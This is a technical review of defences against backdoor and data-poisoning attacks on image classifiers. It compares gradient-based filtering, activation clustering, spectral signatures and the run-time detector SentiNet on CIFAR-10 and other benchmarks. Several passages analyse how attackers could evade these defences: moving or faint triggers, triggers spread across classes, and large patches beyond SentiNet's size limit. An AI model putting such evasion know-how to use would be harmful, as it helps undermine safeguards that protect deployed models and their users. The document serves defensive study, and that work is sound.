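Halving the number of poisoned images weakened some overlay attacks before any defence was applied. In two of the nine overlay attacks, the network still classified nearly half of the triggered images correctly. The single-pixel attacks hardly weakened.

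The repair was less complete on VGG19, where clean accuracy also fell by up to 1.4 points. The lowest accuracy after repair on VGG19, 73.5%, again came from the single-pixel trigger that made the model classify cars as cats. On ResNet-18, accuracy on the same pair after repair was 86.0% with 500 poisoned images and 97.7% with 250. Chan and Ong give one result per setting, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

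For these 36 additional attacks, Chan and Ong report only accuracy before and after the repair. The high accuracy after repair suggests that the earlier steps usually identified the right classes, but the margins by which they did so are unknown.

### Comparison with activation clustering

Activation clustering, the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, also trains a network on the suspect data. For every training image, it records the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer. It then takes each class separately, compresses the activations to about ten numbers per image, and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the images into two groups.

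The reasoning is that the network's activations should differ for a triggered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign, even if it gives both the same label. It detects a stop sign and a trigger in the first, and a speed limit in the second.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test. The simplest test compares the sizes of the groups. On digits and traffic signs, clean classes split fairly evenly, no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poisoned images formed a small separate group. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues prefer a slower test, which retrains the network without the suspicious group and then has it classify those images. The retrained network should give most images in a clean group their existing label, and most images in a poisoned group the label of their true class.

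With 10% of the data poisoned, their method sorted 99.97% of the digit images correctly, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs. They did not test CIFAR-10, on which Chan and Ong obtained much worse results. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Base class → target class | Overlay, Chan and Ong | Overlay, activation clustering | Single pixel, Chan and Ong | Single pixel, activation clustering |
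|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 94.6 / 99.4 | 46.6 / 70.7 | 92.8 / 99.6 | 80.0 / 71.7 |
| Ship → frog | 96.0 / 99.6 | 96.2 / 73.4 | 88.6 / 99.5 | 92.0 / 65.3 |
| Car → cat | 95.6 / 99.2 | 93.4 / 99.8 | 99.0 / 99.7 | 97.4 / 99.4 |
| Plane → bird | 89.8 / 99.7 | 13.0 / 50.6 | 84.4 / 96.8 | 25.4 / 53.4 |
| Horse → deer | 87.4 / 97.5 | 70.8 / 72.4 | 99.0 / 99.9 | 92.4 / 85.8 |
| Truck → bird | 95.4 / 99.5 | 79.8 / 68.4 | 100 / 99.7 | 44.6 / 59.7 |
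| Cat → horse | 95.8 / 98.9 | 6.4 / 59.2 | 95.8 / 99.1 | 97.2 / 72.3 |
| Dog → cat | 89.2 / 99.7 | 45.2 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 99.3 | 59.0 / 64.9 |
| Car → dog | 93.6 / 99.6 | 94.2 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 91.0 / 99.7 |

Activation clustering matched the gradient method when the attacker poisoned images of cars, but failed badly in the other cases. With the overlay that made the model classify planes as birds, it flagged about 2,470 clean birds and only 65 of the 500 poisoned planes. K-means had split the birds roughly in half, apparently by some natural difference between them.

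Chan and Ong suggest that CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs look so alike that triggered images of one class have similar activations to clean images of the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because trucks look nothing like birds, yet activation clustering found fewer than half of the truck images with a single-pixel trigger. Variety within the target class may also matter. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, describes a CIFAR-10 experiment that chose the number of clusters in each class statistically. It found 18 clusters across the ten classes, although only one class was poisoned.

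Part of Chan and Ong's advantage comes from filtering twice. On the overlays, their first pass, made before they know the base class, had an average sensitivity of 77.5%, and their second pass had 93.0%. Activation clustering had 60.6%. Even the first pass wrongly flagged far fewer clean images than activation clustering, with an average specificity of 97.2% compared with 71.6%.

Later tests confirm that activation clustering is unreliable on CIFAR-10. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran it three times on each of 11 attacks, using as few poisoned images as they could. It caught every poisoned image in the attack from *BadNets* and none in six of the others. With whole-image overlays, it caught an average of 65.6% of poisoned images, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. These figures are consistent with two runs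 finding nearly all the poisoned images and one finding none.

### Comparison with spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, scores each image by its squared projection onto the top direction of its class's internal features. It removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

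Chan and Ong write that this method requires knowing the target class, but the published algorithm removes images from every class. With a limit of 500 poisoned images, it would discard 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in all. In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, this hardly affected accuracy on clean images.

Chan and Ong compared the two defences on the single-pixel attacks. The table shows the attack success rate that remained afterwards, in per cent.

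| Base class → target class | Chan and Ong | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Ship → frog | 0 | 0.1 |
| Car → cat | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Plane → bird | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Horse → deer | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Truck → bird | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cat → horse | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Dog → cat | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Car → dog | 0 | 0 |

Chan and Ong fairly call their method competitive. It left a lower attack success rate in six of the nine attacks, but its average was slightly higher, at 2.5% against 2.0%. The remaining success rates of 5% to 7% between cats and dogs are about what a clean network's ordinary errors would produce. The rates for cars misclassified as cats and cats as horses are harder to explain this way, since clean networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments made those mistakes only 0.1% and 0.8% of the time.

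There is no such comparison for overlays, where a method for triggers of variable size most needs testing. Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures only on single pixels and small X and L shapes. Qi and colleagues later found that the method caught 91.8% of overlay images, so large, faint triggers don't necessarily defeat it.

How well spectral signatures works depends on the number of poisoned images and the type of attack. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) tested it and activation clustering on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images with a small sticker. When 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, neither method found more than 6% of the poisoned images. Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the poisoned images from attacks of about this size, so the result seems to depend on the details of the attack.

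*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned training images are correctly labeled and show no visible trigger. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The spectral signatures method flagged 135 images, but in most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned. Chan and Ong's method would probably struggle with this attack too, because it depends on a visible trigger's effect on the gradient.

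### How far the claim about size goes

Chan and Ong tested triggers of 1 pixel and 1,024 pixels, but no sizes in between. Their theory depends on the strength of the poison signal, not its area. Networks also learn a solid patch of a few pixels more easily than a single pixel, so it would be surprising if the method worked on one pixel but failed on a 3 × 3 square.

Faint triggers are a more serious concern. All nine overlays had the same opacity and already produced weaker signals than the pixels did. An attacker could use 10% opacity and poison more images to compensate. The experiments don't show whether the signal would weaken faster than the attack.

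The method also assumes a single base class, whereas many attackers put the trigger on images from every class. If 500 poisoned images labelled as frogs came equally from the other nine classes, about 56 would really be ships. Relabelling all 500 as ships would give about 444 of them a new wrong label. It could also teach the network to associate the trigger with ships, unless the pattern added to the other classes prevented this. Activation clustering coped with a milder version of this problem, still sorting 99.9% of the images correctly when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues mixed poisoned fours, fives and sixes into one target class.

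### Triggers that move

Chan and Ong kept each trigger in one place in their experiments. Their noise model can be extended to estimate what would happen if a trigger moved.

Suppose the attacker uses k places equally often, and the trigger in place j produces the signal μⱼ. Assume that these signals all have the same norm ‖μ‖ and don't overlap, so that they are at right angles to one another. Each place accounts for a share ε/k of the images in the target class, and the second-moment matrix becomes

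Σ = (ε/k)(μ₁μ₁ᵀ + … + μₖμₖᵀ) + ηI

A fixed trigger gives one direction with eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + η. The moving trigger splits the signal across k directions, each with the smaller eigenvalue (ε/k)‖μ‖² + η.

In these experiments, the norm of a fixed trigger's signal had to exceed about 0.05 to stand out from the noise. If the trigger can appear in k places, the threshold rises to about 0.05 × √k. A single-pixel signal with a norm of 0.55 would therefore be lost in the noise once the trigger was spread over around 110 of the 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image, with fewer than five poisoned images per position.

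The clustering would have problems much sooner. The k directions are equally strong, so chance decides which combination of them becomes the top direction. With a trigger that can appear in any of the four corners, the top direction might match one corner. Then 125 of the 500 poisoned images stand out, and the other 375 project to about zero, like clean images. If the top direction instead mixes all four corners equally, every poisoned image has a projection of about 0.28 in magnitude instead of 0.55, but some projections may be positive and others negative. In that case the poisoned images lie on both sides of the clean ones, and a mixture of two clusters can't separate them properly.

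Signals from nearby places may overlap, which helps the defender. If every pair of signals has a cosine similarity of r, the largest eigenvalue is

(ε/k)(1 + (k − 1)r)‖μ‖² + η

With four places and r = 0.5, the top direction keeps 62.5% of the fixed trigger's strength, compared with 25% when r = 0. Chan and Ong use only the top direction, but a defender could measure the length of each image's projection onto several top directions together.

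This calculation assumes that the network responds equally strongly to the trigger wherever it appears, which may not be true of real networks. But attackers can use moving triggers in practice. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, training with varied placements left most attack success rates near 100%. Weng and colleagues put a small sticker in random corners of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. This cut the success rate on an ordinary network from 64.1% to 31.4%. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the rate fell only from 99.9% to 95.1%.

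### False alarms

Chan and Ong ran no test on unpoisoned data, but their tables allow a rough check of how often clean classes would look as suspicious as poisoned ones. Each experiment has eight classes that the attacker didn't use as the target or base. In the overlay experiments, the largest distance among these eight is 1.3 to 1.7 times the average of the other seven. In seven of the nine experiments, this ratio is higher than the target class's ratio of 1.4 in the weakest attack, the overlay that turned cars into dogs.

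In the single-pixel experiments, the same ratio is below 1.5 in eight cases. In the ninth, the plane class stands out with a ratio of 2.6, even though the attack turned trucks into birds. This is higher than the 2.4 for the genuine attack on ships and frogs. A threshold of 2 would have caught 17 of the 18 attacks and raised one false alarm in these 18 substitutes for a clean dataset. This is encouraging, but the threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and the eight classes come from networks that do contain a backdoor.

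After a false alarm, the repair could give a wrong label to nearly half of a clean class's 5,000 images. Chan and Ong expect the mixture to split a clean class into two clusters of almost equal size, and the method treats the smaller one as poisoned. Qi and colleagues did measure false alarms for other detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data. Activation clustering flagged 3.5% of the images, and spectral signatures flagged 15.0%.

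### Later attention to the method

No independent test of Chan and Ong's method seems to have been published. Vakanski's university lecture *Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) groups it with activation clustering, and *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes it among other defences. Qi and colleagues leave it out of their table of detectors, which includes activation clustering and spectral signatures. Activation clustering performed poorly on CIFAR-10, but *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, still uses it as a standard comparison. The only evidence that input gradients work better than activation clustering still comes from Chan and Ong's own experiments.

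## SentiNet: locating a suspicious region and testing it

SentiNet, the detector by Chou and colleagues, checks a single image at run time, whereas Chan and Ong's method compares thousands of training images. SentiNet finds the part of the image that produced the model's answer, then pastes that part onto clean images to check whether the model gives the same answer for them.

To use SentiNet, the defender needs a small set of clean test images, which often come with a deployed model. Chou and colleagues used 100. The defender doesn't need to retrain the model or have examples of attacks. But SentiNet uses gradients from inside the network, so, as Guo and colleagues note, it requires full access to the model. A customer who can only submit images and read the answers therefore can't use it.

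An attacker may have compromised the model by controlling its training, or by trojaning it, which means changing the weights of selected neurons after training so that they respond to a trigger. The attacker may also have left the model unchanged and made an adversarial patch. SentiNet handles all these cases in the same way because it only tests how a region affects the model's predictions.

SentiNet makes two assumptions about the attack. The trigger must be localized, meaning it occupies a small connected part of the picture, and the attack must be universal, meaning one pattern works on many pictures. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) accordingly lists SentiNet among the detectors for patches and stickers. The attacker can make the trigger's colours as strong as they like.

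SentiNet relies on the fact that an attacker's sticker changes the model's answer in more pictures than an ordinary object does. A sticker that fooled the model in only one picture would be of little use, so the attacker needs one that overrides whatever else the camera sees. An ordinary object can also decide the answer for its own picture. For example, a small ship on an empty sea makes a model answer "ship", but pasting that ship into the corner of a street scene usually won't change the answer for that scene.

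### Finding other classes in the picture

Suppose a picture shows a ship with a sticker on it, and the model classifies it as "frog". SentiNet first looks for other classes that the model assigns to parts of the picture. For example, the model may still classify a part that shows the hull without the sticker as "ship".

To divide the picture into parts, SentiNet uses selective search, an algorithm that Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues (2013) published in *Selective Search for Object Recognition*. It starts with many small regions and computes a similarity for every pair of neighbours. In its fullest form, the similarity has four terms, each between 0 and 1:

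s = s(colour) + s(texture) + s(size) + s(fill)

The colour term compares the two regions' colour distributions by taking the smaller of the two shares for each colour and adding these up. If one region is 80% red and 20% white, and its neighbour is 30% red and 70% white, the colour term is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The texture term does the same with measurements of edges in eight directions. The size term is 1 minus the share of the picture that the two regions cover together, which makes small regions merge early. The fill term is high when the regions fit together without gaps, for example when one surrounds the other.

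The algorithm merges the most similar pair of regions, updates the similarities and repeats until the whole picture is one region. Every region that existed along the way is a candidate, so 200 starting regions and 199 merges give 399 candidates. They range from a single porthole to the entire ship. Uijlings and colleagues combine several runs with different colour scales and settings. Their fast version uses eight runs and produces about 2,100 rectangular boxes per picture.

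SentiNet then runs the model on every segment and keeps the k most confident answers. Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly above the number of classes in a typical picture. ImageNet pictures contain about 1.5 classes on average, so they use k = 2.

Neural networks can segment images much faster than selective search, but Chou and colleagues decided against them because an attacker can design a pattern that controls the location and size of the segments. Selective search has no trained weights to exploit in this way.

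The published SentiNet algorithm uses image segments only to find alternative classes, and outlines the suspicious region in a later step. Guo and colleagues say instead that SentiNet needs a trigger with recognisable edges so that a segmentation algorithm can cut it out. Clear edges still help, because they make it more likely that some segments show the real object without the trigger. With a faint overlay on the whole picture, every segment would contain part of the trigger.

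### Drawing a saliency map with Grad-CAM

SentiNet next has to locate the part of the picture that supports each class. It could use a gradient for every pixel, as Chan and Ong do, but the most important pixels are often scattered. Chou and colleagues point out that a mask made of scattered pixels may miss parts of the trigger and is unsuitable for pasting onto other pictures.

They instead use Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which produces a saliency map made of connected areas. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each feature has its own map, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the network detected that feature at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to be the best compromise, because their features correspond to things like parts of objects but still have a location.

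Let yᶜ be the model's score for class c before it converts the scores into probabilities, and let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the strength of feature k in row i and column j. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight is the average effect on the score of a slight increase in the feature, so it is positive for features that support the class and negative for those that count against it. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps using these weights:

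Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, leaving only the places that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the map sometimes highlighted more than that class.

In an invented example, a network has two features. The first responds to the sticker with a strength of 6, and the second responds to a ship's hull with a strength of 4. Each is zero everywhere else.

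For the class "frog", suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The map has a value of 0.5 × 6 = 3 at the sticker. At the hull, the weighted value is −0.2 × 4 = −0.8, which ReLU changes to 0. For the class "ship", suppose the weights are −0.3 and 0.6. The value at the sticker is then −0.3 × 6 = −1.8, which ReLU changes to 0, and the value at the hull is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The two maps highlight different parts of the same picture, and the map for "ship" doesn't highlight the sticker because the sticker lowers the score for that class.

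SentiNet turns each map into a mask by keeping every position whose value is at least 15% of the map's maximum. In the "frog" map, the cut-off is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same 15% to draw boxes around whole objects, for which a low cut-off is useful. It is less suitable for isolating a small sticker because the mask can easily include some of the surroundings.

The map is also coarse. For the VGG network in the *Grad-CAM* experiments, it has 14 × 14 positions, each corresponding to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, so the mask can't closely follow the outline of a small trigger. Even for ordinary objects, Grad-CAM's boxes were accurate enough for only about 62% of the ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly, judging by the reported error rates.

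Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged. An older method called CAM produces similar maps, but the defender first has to replace the network's final layers and retrain it. Chou and colleagues tried this on a trojaned face-recognition network and found that it removed the layers the trigger depended on, so the trigger could no longer be detected.

### Removing the other objects from the mask

The mask for the model's original answer often contains more than the trigger. If the hull's weight for "frog" were 0.2 instead of −0.2, its value in the "frog" map would be 0.8. This is above the cut-off of 0.45, so the mask would cover both the sticker and the hull.

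SentiNet therefore makes a mask for each alternative class and subtracts it from the original mask. The "ship" mask covers the hull but not the sticker, so subtracting it leaves only the sticker. In an example Chou and colleagues give from the trojaned face-recognition network, the original mask covered the trigger and much of the person's face. Subtracting the mask for an alternative class left mostly the trigger.

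The two published versions of SentiNet differ slightly in how they choose regions to test. In the longer one, the algorithm doesn't exclude the model's original answer from the list of alternatives. If the original answer, "frog", came up again, SentiNet would subtract the "frog" mask from itself and have nothing left to test. In the workshop version, Chou and colleagues exclude the original answer and keep the original mask as an additional candidate, which helps when a subtraction has removed part of the trigger. With k = 2, this gives up to three regions to test.

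### Pasting the region onto clean pictures

Every picture has an influential region, so finding one doesn't show that there is an attack. SentiNet cuts out the region, pastes it onto each of the clean test images, and counts how many of them the model now classifies the same way as the original picture. In the example, this is the number of test images that the model labels "frog" once the sticker is on them.

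SentiNet masks the suspicious image at its full size and lays the result over each test image, so the region should land in the same place as in the original. This matters for triggers that work only where they appeared in training, like the fixed square that Li and colleagues tested. If SentiNet pasted regions in random places, it might miss these triggers.

The count also includes test images that already belonged to the class in question, because the published algorithm doesn't exclude them. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this will rarely affect more than one of 100 images. With ten equally common classes, about ten of the 100 would count as fooled even if the defender pasted nothing. The same happens when SentiNet measures clean pictures for comparison, so this shouldn't cause many false alarms, but it makes the count less informative.

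The test works less well if the trigger affects only one base class. Guo and colleagues note that SentiNet implicitly assumes that a backdoor works on any class. If a trigger makes the model misclassify only ships as frogs, and ten of the 100 test images show ships, the region can fool the model on only about ten images, so it would look much like a harmless object. A defender could reduce this problem by adding test images from the alternative classes that SentiNet found in the picture, since one of these may be the true class.

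### Why SentiNet also pastes noise

A large, harmless region can also change the model's prediction. In a close-up of a frog, the frog may fill most of the frame. If SentiNet pastes it onto a street scene, little of the street remains, and "frog" is the correct label for the resulting image. SentiNet would therefore count many images as fooled, as it would for a trigger.

SentiNet therefore runs a second test with an inert pattern, one that the model responds to only weakly. It fills the shape of the region with this pattern, pastes it onto the same test images and records the model's average confidence in its answers. Confidence should stay high if the patch of noise is small, because most of each image is still visible, and fall if the patch is large enough to hide the main object.

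The noise covers the same pixels as the suspicious region, so the second test measures how much the region's area and position disturb the model, regardless of its content. If the region fools the model on many test images but noise of the same shape hardly affects its predictions, the region's content must be responsible.

The table gives invented numbers for three pictures and 100 test images. The model classifies the first and third pictures as "frog" and the second as "ship".

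| Picture | Region that SentiNet cuts out | Share of the picture | Test images that change to the original answer | Average confidence with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with a sticker | The sticker | 2% | 96 of 100 | 0.88 |
| Small ship at sea | The ship | 5% | 4 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Close-up of a frog | Most of the frog | 60% | 90 of 100 | 0.25 |

Only the sticker has both a high count and a high confidence. Its count of 96 is close to the frog's 90, and its confidence of 0.88 is close to the ship's 0.86, so SentiNet needs both values to distinguish it from the other two. Like the close-up, a trigger covering 60% of the picture would hide most of each test image, so its numbers would be similar. This limits the size of trigger that SentiNet can detect.

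SentiNet averages the model's confidence in its predictions, whether or not they are correct. If noise made the model confidently classify everything as a carpet, the average would stay high even though the noise had hidden every object. The inert pattern therefore must not be one the model strongly associates with any class.

Chou and colleagues normally use random noise as the inert pattern, but they also found that their face-recognition network responded weakly to a checkerboard. An attacker who controls training could teach the model to respond to a particular inert pattern, but the defender can choose the pattern after receiving the model and test its effect before relying on it.

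### Comparing the two numbers with clean pictures

The defender still has to decide which combinations of the two numbers are suspicious. Chou and colleagues considered fixed thresholds, but it is hard to know where to set them or which number should matter more. An ordinary classifier could learn the boundary, but it would need examples of attacks, which the defender may not have. SentiNet therefore learns only what clean pictures look like.

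The defender runs both tests on clean pictures and plots each picture as a point. The horizontal axis shows the share of test images fooled, and the vertical axis shows the average confidence with noise. Small harmless regions are mostly at the top left and large ones towards the bottom right. Attacks tend to be at the top right, where there should be few clean pictures. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with 400 points for the trojaned face-recognition network.

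SentiNet then fits a curve along the upper edge of the clean points. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest points in each and fits the curve to them by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical gaps between them and the curve. SentiNet reports an attack if a new picture's point is outside the curve and its shortest distance to the curve is more than a set limit.

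To continue the invented example, suppose the fitted curve is a straight line:

confidence = 0.95 − 0.6 × share fooled

The sticker fooled the model on 96% of the test images. At that rate, the line is at a confidence of 0.37, and the sticker's confidence of 0.88 is far above it. The shortest distance from the sticker to the line is 0.43. The small ship's confidence is 0.86, below the line at 0.93, and the frog close-up's confidence is 0.25, below the line at 0.41. SentiNet therefore accepts both of these harmless pictures.

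A few clean pictures will usually be above the curve, because it is an approximate fit. SentiNet uses their average distance from the curve as its tolerance. If 20 of 400 clean pictures were above the curve by an average of 0.04, the tolerance would be 0.04, and SentiNet would flag the sticker, whose distance is 0.43. It would also flag any of the 20 clean pictures with a distance greater than 0.04, so this rule produces some false alarms.

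#### An inconsistency in the published algorithm

The printed algorithm for the tolerance doesn't match this description. It adds up the distances of the points below the curve, whereas the text refers to clean pictures outside the curve. It then divides by the total number of clean pictures, including those whose distances it left out.

These details could change the results considerably. In the invented example, suppose the other 380 clean pictures are below the line by an average of 0.2. The printed algorithm would give a tolerance of 380 × 0.2 / 400 = 0.19 instead of 0.04, and SentiNet would miss attacks within 0.19 of the line. Correcting only the inequality and still dividing by 400 would give a tolerance of 20 × 0.04 / 400 = 0.002, and SentiNet would flag nearly every clean picture above the line.

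*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tests SentiNet on a different kind of backdoor and describes a threshold estimated from the clean images outside the curve. This agrees with the text by Chou and colleagues and suggests that the inequality in the printed algorithm is a mistake.

Anyone reimplementing the pasting test must also decide how to handle pictures from which SentiNet cuts several candidate regions. The printed algorithm returns only one count and one average confidence, but according to the accompanying text, each region should be checked separately. The defender could then flag the picture if any region is suspicious, though testing more regions creates more chances for a false alarm.

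### Pasting without a saliency map, and removing instead of pasting

The pasting test can be used without Grad-CAM. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) applies it when the defender sees only the model's answers and has at most 30 clean images. Instead of searching for the trigger, the method copies the central part of the suspicious picture onto each clean image, using 16 sizes from 10% to 90% of the picture's width and height. It then counts how often the model gives the same answer as it gave for the suspicious picture.

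The central part of the suspicious picture misses a trigger in the corner, so Fu and colleagues also paste in the other direction, putting the centre of each clean image into the suspicious picture and keeping its border. If the model keeps giving the same answer although the main object has changed, the border may contain a trigger. As in SentiNet, a large central region can still make the model predict the class of a harmless object, so they compare the results at all 16 sizes with those for clean pictures.

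A defender can also remove a region and check whether the model's answer changes. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method for this called TRIM. TRIM divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects. It removes one region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and has the model classify the result. TRIM needs neither clean images nor access to the model's internals.

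Removing a region provides weaker evidence than pasting it into other pictures. If removing the sticker from the ship changes the answer from "frog" to "ship", the sticker was probably responsible. But removing the ship from a clean picture also changes the answer. TRIM therefore doesn't test large regions, which it assumes are the main object or the background, so it could miss a large trigger. It could also mistake a small harmless object for a trigger if the model's answer depends on that object. SentiNet would be less likely to make this mistake, because the object would also have to change the model's answer on many unrelated pictures.

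Removing the trigger can restore the correct answer. Februus, which Guo and colleagues describe as inspired by SentiNet, uses Grad-CAM to find the influential region and a generative network to repaint it. Chou and colleagues suggest a simpler method that uses SentiNet's own mask. After detecting an attack, the defender could cover the masked region with the inert pattern and use the model's new answer. For the ship with the sticker, a small patch of noise would cover the trigger and leave the rest of the ship visible.

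## SentiNet: detection rates and limits

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had built: a face recogniser with a trojan, a road-sign detector backdoored through poisoned training data, and an ImageNet classifier without a backdoor, which they attacked with an adversarial patch. They counted an attack only if it changed the network's answer. This makes sense for a run-time check, since a trigger or patch that doesn't fool the network does no harm.

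### The trojaned face recogniser

The trojan makes the network identify anybody as the actor A.J. Buckley when a square trigger appears in the photograph. Chou and colleagues added the square to 400 photographs of faces, and the attack worked on 368 of them. SentiNet detected 365 of these 368 and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs.

Without subtracting the masks for alternative classes, SentiNet caught only 323 of the 368 attacks. The network seemed to respond to the trigger in combination with parts of the original face, so the saliency map often highlighted both. The resulting large region makes the attack look more like a harmless close-up.

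The choice of inert pattern hardly mattered. SentiNet caught the same share of attacks with a checkerboard as with random noise, and it flagged two clean photographs with the checkerboard and one with the noise.

### The poisoned road-sign detector

The road-sign network, from Gu and colleagues, classifies a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. It is an object detector that normally searches a whole scene for signs, but SentiNet requires a classifier. Chou and colleagues therefore skipped the search by placing each cropped sign on a larger blank image and giving the network the sign's exact location.

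SentiNet caught about 85% of the 130 attacks that worked and flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for this weaker result. Some of the cropped signs were as small as 30 × 30 pixels, and the layer that supplies the saliency map is smaller in this network, so the map is coarser. On a sign that size, the flower is only a few pixels wide, and a coarse mask includes much of the sign around it. Subtracting masks reduced false alarms from 34 to 19 but hardly changed the share of attacks caught.

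The backdoor may also have contributed. It makes the network misclassify stop signs, but the test images came from several classes of sign. If the flower has little effect on other signs, pasting it onto them will change few of the network's classifications. Chou and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Adversarial patches, on screen and in print

For the ImageNet classifier, Chou and colleagues enlarged the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues to cover about 25% of the picture and pasted it at random positions on 400 photographs. The classifier labelled 338 of them "toaster". SentiNet detected 333 of these and also flagged 19 of 400 clean photographs.

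They then put two slightly smaller patches on opposite sides of each picture. This attack worked on 369 pictures. According to the results table, SentiNet caught 99.2% of them, or 366, but the text of the workshop version gives 368. In 97.4% of cases, SentiNet's mask covered large parts of both patches. SentiNet needed no changes for this test, because a saliency map can highlight several separate places at once.

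The workshop version adds a test with a printed patch on video. SentiNet caught the attack in 93.7% of 541 frames and passed 90.2% of 610 clean frames. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so these 1,151 frames provide much less evidence than 1,151 separate photographs would.

SentiNet caught the printed patch less often than the digital one, and it raised about twice as many false alarms. This video result does not support Chou and colleagues' argument that SentiNet could work best in real scenes. They reason that a physical sticker has to work in varying light and from different angles, and that an attack that strong is easier to detect.

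The table summarises the experiments, in per cent.

| Experiment | Attacks caught | Attacks caught without mask subtraction | Clean pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged without mask subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recogniser | 99.2 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Poisoned road-sign detector | 85.1 | 85.6 | 13.1 | 23.4 |
| One adversarial patch | 98.5 | 98.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Two adversarial patches | 99.2 | – | 4.8 | – |
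| Printed patch on video | 93.7 | – | 9.8 | – |

### The 96.22% average

The workshop version reports that SentiNet detects 96.22% of attacks on average. This is the mean of five results: two of 99.2% for the face recogniser, 85.0% for the road signs, 98.5% for one adversarial patch and 99.2% for two patches.

The two results for the face recogniser come from the same network and trigger, and differ only in the inert pattern. The average includes both, along with two results for the ImageNet classifier and one for the road-sign detector, which had the lowest rate. It leaves out the video test. The longer version of the paper uses one result per network and reports an average of 94.26%.

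These averages differ by only two points. More importantly, both come from just three networks and three patterns, so neither reliably indicates how often SentiNet would catch a new trigger on a new network.

### False alarms

A run-time detector checks every picture, and most of them will be clean. If 100 of 100,000 pictures contained an adversarial patch, SentiNet would catch about 99 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 4.75%, it would also flag about 4,700 clean pictures, so only 2% of its alarms would be real. At the face recogniser's rate of 0.25%, there would be about 250 false alarms, and 28% of the alarms would be real.

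These rates may also be optimistic. Chou and colleagues seem to have measured false alarms on the same clean pictures they used to fit the curve that separates clean pictures from attacks. New clean pictures would probably fall outside the curve more often.

Other researchers have found that SentiNet wrongly rejects clean pictures at a higher rate, around 10% in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*. In every attack it missed in that study, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately.

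*Jujutsu* (2021), which proposes a competing defence against adversarial patches, also found that SentiNet had a high false-alarm rate, and that its own rate was 77.3% lower. It attributes the false alarms to SentiNet pasting the suspicious region at a random position, where it can cover the test image's main object. But SentiNet's published algorithm appears to keep the region in its original position, so part of the difference may come from how *Jujutsu* implemented SentiNet.

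### The size limit

The larger a patch is, the more the network's confidence falls in the test with noise, because the noise hides more of each test image. Chou and colleagues measured this with adversarial patches of increasing size. Partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the picture fell on the clean side of the curve but still fooled the network about 90% of the time. A square patch covering 35% of the picture is about 59% as wide as the picture.

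Chou and colleagues consider this limit unavoidable. They point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster will also make a classifier output "toaster", and a person would agree with that label. SentiNet is meant to catch small regions that have an unreasonable influence on the output.

This argument is less convincing for planted triggers. A backdoor attacker can choose a pattern that looks nothing like the target class. A large striped panel might make a network classify a ship as a frog, but no person would make the same mistake. A partly transparent patch also leaves the original object visible, so a person could still recognise it.

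The size experiment used only adversarial patches on the ImageNet classifier. The size limit for a planted trigger could be different, because it depends on how confidence falls in the backdoored network and on where the curve drawn from the clean pictures lies.

### Tests against an informed attacker

Chou and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knows how SentiNet works could evade it. An attacker able to alter every pixel could control the saliency map, but one limited to a small region couldn't make it highlight somewhere else. When the researchers designed patches to fool the network without being highlighted on the map, at most 10% succeeded at both.

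An attacker could also place several patches that each target a different class. SentiNet would then find one and miss the others, so the defender would have to repeat the check until it found no more patches. Each repetition adds to the run time.

The defender must also keep the inert pattern secret. The checkerboard results suggest the defender can switch patterns without losing accuracy, at least on the face recogniser.

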